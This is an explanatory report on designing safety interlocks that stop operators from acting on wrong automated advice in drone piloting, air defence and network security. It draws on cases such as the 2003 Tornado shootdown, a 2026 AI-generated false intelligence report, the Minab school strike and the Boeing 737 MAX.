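# Safety interlocks for operators who follow wrong automated advice in remote piloting and cyber defence

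## Why operators follow wrong automated advice, and what an interlock does about it

A safety interlock prevents or interrupts an action until a stated condition holds. For example, a microwave oven does not run while its door is open. In remote piloting and cyber defence, the hazard is often an operator who is about to follow a wrong automated recommendation. Operators in both fields act on automated recommendations throughout a shift, and the occasional wrong one usually looks the same as the rest. An interlock for this hazard needs a trigger, the condition that activates it, such as a disagreement between two sensors or any command to fire a weapon.

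### The loss of a Tornado in 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both airmen, according to the British accident summary quoted in The Register (2004). Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system whose computer sorts radar contacts into types. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters such as the battery's own, and the crew fired in what they believed was self-defence.

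The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, according to the Ministry of Defence summary. If this crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board of inquiry also found the computer's classification criteria too loose for the known Iraqi threat, and the rules of engagement too weak to protect a friendly aircraft. The Tornado carried identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a radio challenge with a coded reply. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that investigators suspected the equipment had lost power, although it seemed to the aircrew to be working normally. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. The American investigation found no negligence by the Patriot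 crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The computer's classification was a cue, meaning any alert, verdict or other output of an automated system that informs an operator about the situation or recommends an action. Compliance is following a cue, and reliance is taking no action because the system gave no alert. The Patriot crew complied when they shot at the Tornado. This was a commission error, which is a wrong action someone takes because a cue recommended it. If a real missile had come in without an alert and the crew had done nothing, that would have been an omission error, which is a failure to take a needed action because no cue prompted it. Most interlocks can only help with commission errors because they work by interrupting an action.

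Automation bias is the tendency to give automated cues too much weight relative to other available evidence. The term comes from cockpit research. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, applied it to errors that arise when people use cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) applies the term only when other evidence contradicts the cue, so a pilot's error in following a bad instruction does not count as automation bias if nothing on the instruments contradicted it.

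The Tornado is a doubtful case by that test. Jovchevski and colleagues count it as automation bias because Patriot operators had noticed that some displays were wrong. The official findings emphasise the criteria, the rules, the training and the silent transponder. A careful crew that checked everything it could in that minute might still have fired. The distinction matters to interlock designers because a mechanism that only makes operators check more carefully doesn't help when the available information wouldn't reveal the error.

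### What the cockpit experiments found

The best-known figures come from a simulated engine fire. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared crews using electronic checklists with crews using paper ones. The automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those using a paper checklist.

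Later writers repeat these percentages, but they probably rest on very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) appears to describe the same simulation. Twelve airline crews each flew a four-leg short-haul trip with one of three checklists: paper, an electronic version where the crew acknowledged each item, or an electronic version that detected completed items automatically. If the crews were split evenly, each group had four, so 75% against 25% means three crews against one. With four shutdowns among eight crews, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about a quarter of the time.

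Other work with professional pilots has found similar results. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a trial in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false message on the engine alerting display. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right rule but did not apply it. Mosier's *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009) adds that pilots in simulations "remembered" several indicators confirming an engine fire and used them to justify the shutdown, although the simulator had shown none. If an interlock only requires operators to confirm that they have checked, they may therefore confirm it sincerely and be wrong.

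Mosier, Skitka and Heers also tested whether holding pilots accountable for their performance helps, and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but this finding came from a post hoc analysis and may only show that careful pilots also feel responsible.

Experiments with students used larger samples. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes one in which 80 undergraduates performed a simplified flying task on a desktop computer. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button at each waypoint on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had told these participants that the aid could fail and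 that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could have caught every error by checking the screen.

Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Those with the aid also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They estimated the aid's accuracy at about 82%, when its instructions were right 94% of the time, so overrating its accuracy does not explain these errors. Commission errors were more common among participants who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring.

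Participants with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. Removing the automation would have prevented the errors caused by its wrong cues but led to a larger number of other errors. The simplest argument for an interlock is that it aims to catch the wrong cues while keeping the benefit of the right ones.

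Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Some heard that they could verify the aid's instructions, others that they must, and others learned about automation bias and the errors it causes. Half also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Adding a second crew member, ordering participants to verify and displaying the word made no difference. Training about the bias cut the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59, which was still more than two in five, and had no effect on omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in a journal article, but apparently from the same experiment, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

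The failure of the "Verify" label is weaker evidence against prompts in general than it might seem. The word appeared with every instruction, right or wrong, so it gave participants no reason to check one more carefully than another. The experiment did not test a prompt that appears only under certain conditions. The participants were also students doing a button-pressing task for course credit, though the professional pilots did not do visibly better despite their training.

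The reason operators follow wrong automated advice is still disputed. One explanation is that checking takes effort and the advice is usually right, so operators rely on it instead of checking. The rival explanation is overtrust, in which operators think the machine's judgement is better than it is. Jovchevski and colleagues use the two explanations to separate a weak form of the bias, where the operator never consults the contradicting evidence, from a strong form, where the operator sees the evidence and follows the advice anyway. An interlock that displays the evidence should help with the weak form, but it may achieve little against the strong form because the operator has already discounted that evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues also note the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system err reject its advice even where it outperforms them. An interlock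 that repeatedly prompts operators to doubt good advice could plausibly encourage this.

The problem also occurs outside simulators. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examine it in Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus airliners, and US Army and Navy air defence.

### Operators who see only a display

An airline pilot who doubts a fire warning can sometimes check it by smelling for smoke, listening for a change in the engine's sound or looking out of the window. A remote pilot has only what the system transmits. According to Mosier, even pilots in ordinary cockpits now judge mostly by whether their displays agree with one another, and in bad weather they may have no other test.

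Displays can mislead operators even when they agree with each other. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into high ground near Strasbourg. Investigators believed that the pilots had meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, for which the setting reads "-33". In the mode that was active, the same digits commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The cockpit looked almost exactly as it would have on a correct approach.

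Video and telemetry from a remote aircraft arrive late and sometimes stop, so the operator acts on out-of-date information, and each command takes more time to reach the aircraft. A frozen image of clear sky looks much like a live one unless the display shows how old it is. Delay also leaves the operator less time to check a cue. Mosier reports that airline pilots under time pressure searched less thoroughly and diagnosed faults less accurately, especially when the indicators conflicted.

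One person may also supervise several machines. Engineers call this supervisory control. The human sets goals and watches while the automation steers. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, writing about networked warfare, list information overload and decision biases among ten challenges of such work. An operator who divides attention evenly among four aircraft has fifteen seconds a minute for each, so a cue that takes thirty seconds to verify will either go unverified or take time from the other three.

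Crews aboard a ship can also work under some of these conditions. On 22 December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just started in the ship's combat information centre and did not know that the identification system was malfunctioning. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, although several other data points should have marked them as friendly. The pilots ejected and survived. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that the Navy's investigators called the commanding officer's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent". There is little doubt that contradicting evidence was available to this crew, which is less certain in the Tornado case.

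A network defender is in much the same position. Defenders usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's networks, sorts alerts and responds to attacks. Analysts there see an intrusion only through log entries, alerts and a tool's verdict on them, all of which depend on sensors that may report late or fail. A small team may cover thousands of machines. An analyst who cuts a payroll server off from the network because a tool wrongly labelled it as infected makes a commission error, as does one who closes a genuine alert because the tool marked it harmless. An analyst who does nothing about an intrusion because no alert came makes an omission error. Like a military drone pilot, but unlike most civil pilots, the defender may also face an opponent who is working to make the display wrong.

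### Four responses, by the authority they remove

Once its trigger fires, an interlock can respond in four ways. In order of how much authority each takes from the operator, they are:

1. A prompt warns or questions the operator but leaves the action available. An analyst about to isolate the payroll server might see a note that a second sensor reports the machine clean, and can go ahead at once regardless.
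2. A delay holds the action for a set time or until a further approval. The operator still chooses what to do but no longer controls when it happens.
3. A block refuses the action. The operator can do something else, or nothing, but cannot do this.
4. A takeover puts the automation in the operator's place, for a time or until the task ends. A remote aircraft that pulls up by itself when its pilot is steering it into a hillside has taken over. Of the four, only takeover can supply an action that the operator failed to start.

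The responses are ordered by authority, which does not closely track how effective they are or how much harm they can do. Based on the board's findings, a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. But if the contact had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay might have killed the Patriot crew. A delay that lasts longer than the time available to act amounts to a block. Stopping a correct action is a false intervention, and the harm it does depends far more on the task than on what the response is called.

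Takeover is easy to confuse with operator override, because people call both "override". An operator override is a control that lets the human switch off or overrule the interlock, so it passes authority from the machine to the person, the opposite of a takeover. A designer can add an operator override to any of the four responses, but this changes the response's effect. For example, a block that the operator can lift with one keystroke works in practice much like a prompt.

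### One error and the whole system

If a delay had stopped the Patriot battery from firing, the Tornado would have landed. But the loose classification criteria would still have been in its computer, and that battery, or any other using the same criteria, could have misclassified the next aircraft on a similar flight path.

Systemic failure means harm that spreads beyond one operator's error because many people, machines or decisions depend on the same faulty element. This definition is narrower than some current usage. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), for example, includes effects on labour markets and human autonomy under "systemic risks". In a security operations centre (SOC), the faulty element might be a bad detection rule that a vendor sends to all its customers at once. An interlock at one customer could stop an analyst there from acting on the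 rule while hundreds of analysts elsewhere disconnect healthy machines.

An interlock may also depend on the same faulty component as the advice, so that one fault corrupts the advice and stops the interlock from catching the error. This is called a common-cause failure. A Patriot interlock that blocked firing on any aircraft giving a friendly IFF reply, for example, would have protected most returning jets. But if the Tornado's transponder was dead, as the investigators suspected, the interlock would have received no reply either and would have let the crew fire.

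## Deciding which actions need an interlock

Operators may act on automated advice hundreds of times in a shift. Most of those actions need no interlock, because a mistake does little harm or is easy to correct, and interrupting all of them would slow the work and teach operators to dismiss the interruptions. A designer can pick out the actions that matter in four steps:

1. List the actions that a cue can lead to, including those that other people take further down the line.
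2. Trace each path from the cue to the harm, noting every person, system and document on the way.
3. For each action, ask whether anyone can undo it, how far the harm would spread, and how many seconds or hours remain in which to stop it.
4. Place the interlock at the last point on the path where stopping is still cheap.

The list should contain actions rather than cues because one cue can lead to several actions. Suppose a security tool wrongly labels a payroll server as infected. If an analyst disconnects the server, a colleague can reconnect it within minutes, with little disruption unless it is payday. If the analyst erases it, the team can restore it only from a good backup. Erasing the server therefore needs an interlock far more than disconnecting it does.

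The time remaining depends on whether the action has started. If aircraft are already on their way to a target, it ends when they arrive. If an interlock is holding the action back, it ends when waiting becomes more dangerous than a mistake. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have waited about a minute, because a real missile would have hit them after that.

The fourth step places the interlock late because most cues never lead to anything harmful, so an early interlock would mostly interrupt harmless work. Suppose that 10,000 chatbot answers a week lead to 20 orders to launch aircraft. A ten-minute check on every answer would take about 1,670 hours of staff time, while the same check on every order would take a little over three. Stopping an action is usually more disruptive the further it has gone, but the later check is still better as long as an order can be cancelled with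 little disruption and the checker can still find out where the information came from.

### Where the method comes from

The first two steps borrow from system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard-analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed and described with John Thomas in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). Older techniques, such as fault tree analysis, mostly look for components that could fail. STPA also covers accidents in which every component works as designed but someone gives the wrong command.

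An analyst using STPA starts by naming the losses to prevent, such as a death or a week without payroll, and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram, called the control structure, showing who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. The next step is to consider four ways each command could be unsafe. With a command to disconnect a server, nobody might disconnect an infected server, someone might disconnect a healthy one, the command might come after the malware has spread, or someone might reconnect the server before it is clean. The analysis therefore includes omission errors, even though most interlocks cannot catch them.

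The last stage is to work out why anyone would give the unsafe command. STPA calls a person's or program's picture of the thing under control a process model. Unsafe commands often come from a wrong process model, so the analyst traces the model back through the displays, databases and reports that produced it. Tracing a path from cue to harm applies the same idea to automated advice.

STPA can identify hundreds of unsafe commands in a large system, but it does not rank them or give probabilities. The questions about undoing, spread and time provide a way to rank them.

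### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East circulated within the US military. According to the report, the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

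The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which retells CNN's account, the chatbot combined open-source material with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

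This second use of AI hid where the finding had come from. A chatbot's answer on a screen is easy to recognize, but in the standard format the same finding looked like the work of an analyst who had weighed the sources, and military officials trust documents of that kind, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. Readers apparently did not know that the report was still an automated cue, so training them about automation bias would probably have done little good, and an interlock set to trigger on machine-generated advice would not have triggered.

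Officials looked at the report closely only shortly before the planned operation. Four sources told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. The reason for the closer look is not public, so officials may have caught the false report by luck rather than through a check that would work again.

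The cue led, or could have led, to at least three actions. The first was sending the report, which one of CNN's sources said "almost started a war". The analyst could have withdrawn it, although people who had read it might have gone on believing it. The second was launching the aircraft. Commanders could recall them, but the launch would still have used fuel and perhaps revealed their plans. The third would have been boarding the ship, which nobody could have undone and which could have led to fighting between the United States and China.

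A cargo ship usually spends days at sea, so there was probably time for an hour's checking. The order to launch was the last point at which a check would have caused little disruption. An interlock could have held that order until someone other than the report's author had traced the claim back to the original intelligence on the manifest. A second reader matters because, according to several of CNN's sources, junior analysts in particular tend to trust these tools too readily.

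That check only works if the reader can see which findings came from a machine. The path therefore needs a second, smaller interlock that blocks the report from being sent until it has a label for each AI-generated finding and a link to the underlying intelligence. Authors in a hurry may leave a label off, so it would be safer for the software to add it. This would be hard to arrange at present because, according to experts quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no common standard for verifying the tools' output.

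An interlock on the chatbot itself would be in the wrong place, because very few of the prompts it receives can be about boarding a ship. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's AI service, and had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months.

All of this comes from CNN's anonymous sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence about the ship's manifest originated, did not respond to CNN's questions. It is not known whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, what the ship was really carrying, or what checks the report passed before it circulated. One source told CNN that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

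### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, according to the Associated Press (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, while Amnesty International put the toll at 156 people, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting told the Washington Post (2026) that the initial military investigation pointed to an American strike.

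The school building was once inside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target information to the military, still listed the building as part of the base.

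One analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which retells a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but never updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

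The stale record then went into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that gathers intelligence from many sources and helps commanders plan strikes. The site became a recommended target for the first day, according to officials quoted in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation. Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target, but all began from the same wrong classification, as The New Indian Express explains. If five reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of catching an error, they will all miss it about 3% of the time. If they all rely on the same record, they may miss it nearly every time.

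Two optional checks could have tested the classification itself. Target vetting examines whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but it is unclear whether anyone began it for this strike. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. The other check was a review by a specialist in preventing civilian harm, and NDTV reports that none took place. The team responsible at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the operation, had shrunk from ten people to one.

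The Pentagon's target-development platform also had built-in alerts that intelligence needed re-verifying, but senior commanders set them aside, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Two sources gave "expediency" as the reason, Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*. These alerts were prompts, since they left commanders free to approve the strike.

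CNN's account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's, in which confidence in the classification stayed high throughout, but both could be true. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, so alerts about old records were probably common, and commanders may have treated them as routine rather than as a reason to doubt the classification of a particular building.

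#### Where an interlock could have gone

Nobody can undo a missile strike on an occupied building, but the planners of this strike had much more time than the Patriot crew, which had a single minute. Their target could not move, and it had been a school for about a decade. They had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days, according to The New Indian Express, but the United States was choosing when to attack. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that hurrying to hit pre-planned targets is not comparable to responding to an attack without time to plan.

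US targeting doctrine has six phases: setting objectives, developing targets, analysing capabilities, the commander's decision, carrying out the mission, and assessing the results. Just Security places the likely failure in target development, when staff are supposed to confirm that a site is a lawful target on current information. The commander's decision is the last point at which removing one building from a list of 1,000 takes almost no work. After that, it means replanning a mission, and after launch it may be impossible.

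An interlock at that point could refuse approval for any fixed site until someone had compared it with recent imagery. At an hour per site, 50 analysts would need two and a half eight-hour days to check 1,000 sites. That is a heavy load before a war, but any site they had not reached could have waited. Analysts had reportedly updated the records for mobile and higher-threat targets first and fixed sites last. That order makes sense for tracking targets that move, but it meant that the fixed sites, which could most easily wait, had the records most in need of checking.

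The interlock would also have to check the date of the image, because an operator could honestly tick a box marked "imagery reviewed" after looking at an outdated one. NDTV, citing the New York Times, reports that targeting officials worked from seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school.

The number of missiles also matters, because each launch is a separate action. Just Security reports three strikes on the compound, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had moved the pupils. NDTV reports two missiles. It is not publicly known whether anyone reassessed the target between impacts or could have stopped the later missiles.

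The law of war similarly requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and what is feasible depends partly on the time they have. According to NDTV, a UN investigation found that the United States failed in this duty at Minab. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also treats the use of outdated intelligence there as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

#### What CENTCOM has changed

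CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM has added more open-source information to its targeting process and strengthened the review of planned targets before commanders authorise a strike.

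The open-source information is probably the most useful addition, because it doesn't depend on the military database. Commercial satellite images showed the school's walls and playground years before the strike. The new flags are less reassuring because they are prompts, and if CNN's sources are right, commanders had prompts in February and approved the strikes anyway. The stronger review could do more if approval has to wait for it, which is unclear from the published accounts. Maven also cannot correct the authoritative database, so a wrong record it flags may stay there for other users to find.

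#### What remains disputed about AI's role

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The investigating officers submitted their findings to CENTCOM in April, according to a US official quoted by Cohen, and The Yeshiva World reported in late September that the findings were still unreleased. Most public information comes from anonymous officials, who disagree about how much AI contributed.

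The Decoder reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to the New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the campaign who say humans were at fault. The New Indian Express concludes that nothing published establishes that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

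Officials also told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM personnel had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both statements are accurate, some staff were counting on a check that the supplier had never agreed to provide. An STPA control structure can expose such a gap before an accident, because the analyst has to write down who is responsible for each check.

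The dispute makes little difference to where the interlock belongs. An interlock that blocked approval of strikes based on stale records would have protected the school whether a person or a program had put it on the list.

### Matching the response to the action

The harder an action is to undo, the more authority an interlock can reasonably take from the operator. The choice of interlock also depends on how much time the operator has, because a second approval that takes ten minutes is no use when the operator has ten seconds.

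An action can move into a more serious category when it affects many systems. Blocking a web address on one laptop is easy to undo, but pushing the same block to 10,000 machines may cut a hospital off from its suppliers, and someone then has to find out which machines lost which service.

Firing in self-defence with only seconds to decide fits none of the categories well, since both firing and waiting may kill someone. A block on firing is sometimes easier to justify in remote piloting than it would have been for the Patriot crew, because the pilot is not aboard and holding fire may risk only the aircraft. This does not apply if the drone is protecting people on the ground.

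The table gives a starting point for each combination. Each cell lists a drone action, then a network action, both taken on advice that may be wrong.

| | Seconds available | Minutes to days available |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | **No interlock.** Drone: pointing the camera at a contact that the software has marked. Network: blocking one outside address for ten minutes. | **Prompt.** Drone: moving a search to an area that the software recommends. Network: quarantining one suspicious email. |
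| **Costly to undo** | **Prompt.** Drone: breaking off a landing after an obstacle warning. Network: disconnecting the payroll server while ransomware seems to be spreading. | **Delay.** Drone: abandoning a mission after a fault warning. Network: resetting every employee's password. |
| **Impossible to undo** | **Takeover.** Drone: descending towards a hillside on a wrong altitude reading. Network: closing an alert marked harmless while ransomware is destroying files. | **Block.** Drone: firing at a fixed building on the basis of an old record. Network: erasing a server and its backups. |

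## How an interlock can tell that the advice is wrong

An automated adviser that could detect an error in its recommendation would usually have made a different one. An interlock that processes the same data in the same way will reach the same wrong conclusion. The interlock therefore needs information that the adviser lacked or did not use, or it must work without assessing the advice.

Some triggers depend on the state of the aircraft or network, the severity of the action, or the operator's behaviour, without assessing the advice itself. Others use evidence that the advice is wrong, such as an independent sensor or record, a second model's answer, or the adviser's uncertainty. Designers can combine the two kinds, for example by using severity to select which actions to check and an independent record to decide which of those to stop.

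### Triggers that ignore the advice

A state limit fires when an action would take the aircraft or network outside a range the designer chose. On a drone, it might prevent descent to less than 100 metres above the ground, whatever the route planner recommends. On a network, it might prevent an analyst from disconnecting more than 20 machines an hour, which would contain the damage from a bad detection rule.

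Airliners also have state limits, and the same trigger can lead to a block or a prompt, depending on the manufacturer. Kahn and colleagues explain that Airbus uses hard limits that the pilot cannot exceed, while Boeing uses soft limits that warn the pilot but let the pilot override them.

State limits cannot catch a wrong action that stays within the allowed range. For example, a limit of 20 machines an hour would not stop an operator from disconnecting one healthy payroll server. State limits also depend on good measurements. In 2009, ice made the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 inconsistent, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, which the automation would normally have prevented.

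A severity trigger activates for every action in a listed category, such as firing a weapon from a drone or erasing a server. It needs no sign of an error, so it can stop an action even when all the available evidence supports the wrong advice. But it interrupts right and wrong actions alike. If 99 of every 100 erasures are justified, 99 of every 100 interventions are false alarms, so this trigger suits rare actions best. It also misses harm that builds up from small steps, such as an analyst closing 50 genuine alerts one at a time.

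The operator's behaviour can also trigger the interlock. A drone operator might approve a target four seconds after receiving a 30-second video clip, or an analyst might accept a verdict of "harmless" without opening the log behind it. In both cases the operator cannot have reviewed the evidence, and the interlock can detect this without determining whether the advice is right.

However, this trigger will sometimes fire on good decisions, because experienced operators often recognise a routine case at a glance and operators in an emergency like the Patriot crew's have to act fast. The trigger also misses operators who look at the evidence and follow the wrong advice anyway, and anyone can defeat it by leaving the clip running for 30 seconds.

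### Triggers that look for evidence against the advice

An independent sensor or record is often the most useful source of evidence. A drone's interlock can compare the altitude from satellite navigation with that from a radar that measures the distance to the ground, and stop a descent if they differ too much. Before an analyst disconnects a supposedly infected server, an interlock can check whether the firewall recorded any traffic from the server to the attacker's address.

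If two sources disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which, so the interlock can stop the action or request help but cannot safely choose the right answer by itself. It will miss the error if both sources are wrong in the same way, or if the second source has no information on the question. For example, a firewall has no traffic to record from malware that has not yet contacted its controller.

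An interlock can sometimes use signs of the adviser's own uncertainty, which the recommendation may leave out, to tell that the advice might be wrong. Image-recognition software usually gives each label a score, so an interlock could hold a strike if the software labelled the target vehicle as a missile launcher with a score of only 0.55. A language model may not give a usable score, but an interlock can give the model the same security alert five times and activate if its explanations differ.

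Relying on the model's own confidence requires no second system, but it misses confident errors, which are the ones most likely to convince an operator. Asking a model to check its own answer has a similar weakness. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors. The models caught the same errors when the errors appeared to come from elsewhere.

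A second model can provide that outside view. A drone's interlock might use another image-recognition model trained on different pictures, and a security team might run each alert through another company's language model. How much this helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known single-source trigger to fail is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), these engines would have made the control column feel lighter near a stall than regulations allow. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

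MCAS worked much like an interlock that takes over, although it was not designed to catch wrong advice. It activated when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, rose above a threshold. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one.

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor miscalibrated by 21 degrees, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*, which summarises the Indonesian investigation. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes what followed. Once the pilots had retracted the flaps, the aircraft's automated MCAS system pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots reversed this with switches on the control wheel, but releasing the switches reset MCAS, and five seconds later it acted again on the same false reading. MCAS paused while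 the flaps were extended again, then acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered almost every movement, but only partly countered the last few. All 189 people on board died.

The pilots had an operator override, a pair of switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor. Another crew had used it on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely. That crew reported the airspeed and altitude alerts but, according to AVweb, not the stabiliser fault, so the next crew did not know about it.

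On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 suddenly read 59 degrees higher than its twin. This crew apparently did use the cut-out switches, but the stabiliser was already holding the nose down and they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight data suggest that the switches were back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

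Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and correct it. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause the movement. In the real flights, the false reading that triggered MCAS wrongly also made the captain's control column shake, which is a stall warning, and set off alerts about disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes. These extra warnings made the fault harder for the pilots to diagnose. An alert that the two sensors disagreed would have pointed to the cause, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional gauge.

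#### The redesigned trigger and its limits

In November 2020, the FAA approved new software that makes MCAS use both sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight and a warning light comes on. If they agree more closely, the computer takes the middle value of the two readings and its own previous result, which limits the effect of an oscillating sensor.

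Boeing also limited what MCAS can do if the trigger is still wrong. The original version could move the stabiliser further each time it reset, however far the stabiliser had already moved. The new version can move it only once, by at most 2.5 degrees, each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold, and the pilots' switches no longer reset MCAS. If repeated activations moved the stabiliser too far, MCAS would shut down while the pilots could still hold the aircraft level with the control column alone. A separate monitor compares the commands from the two flight-control computers, because a faulty computer could move the stabiliser even when the sensor readings are good.

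MCAS cannot always compare its two sensors. If the electronics detect that one sensor's circuit has failed, MCAS continues with the other sensor alone. The FAA accepts this because a second failure on the same flight is extremely improbable and could cause only one limited movement. With no comparison to catch that second failure, the limits on MCAS's authority protect the aircraft.

### Missed and false interventions

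The check between the sensors is an interlock, since it stops MCAS from acting on a bad reading. If its threshold is too high, it will let bad readings through, which is a missed intervention, and if the threshold is too low, it will shut MCAS off when nothing is wrong, which is a false one.

Two working sensors never give exactly the same reading, because each has its own tolerances and the air flows differently past the two sides of the fuselage. According to the FAA, Boeing chose a threshold of 5.5 degrees to allow for this variation while still catching wrong readings. The table compares that choice with two invented alternatives.

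| MCAS shuts off if the sensors differ by more than | Lion Air fault (about 20°) | Ethiopian Airlines fault (about 59°) | Two healthy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | Caught | Caught | Probably many false shutdowns |
| 5.5° (Boeing's choice) | Caught | Caught | Few false shutdowns |
| 30° | Missed | Caught | Almost no false shutdowns |

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does as well as how often it happens. Wrongly shutting down MCAS does little harm because airliners rarely fly in the conditions where it is needed, but wrongly overriding a Patriot crew could be fatal.

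Waiting for a disagreement to persist also reduces false interventions. The 737 MAX's sensor-disagreement alert appears only after the readings have differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. But the same wait would use up a sixth of the time available to a Patriot crew with one minute to decide. Reducing false and missed interventions at the same time requires giving the trigger better evidence.

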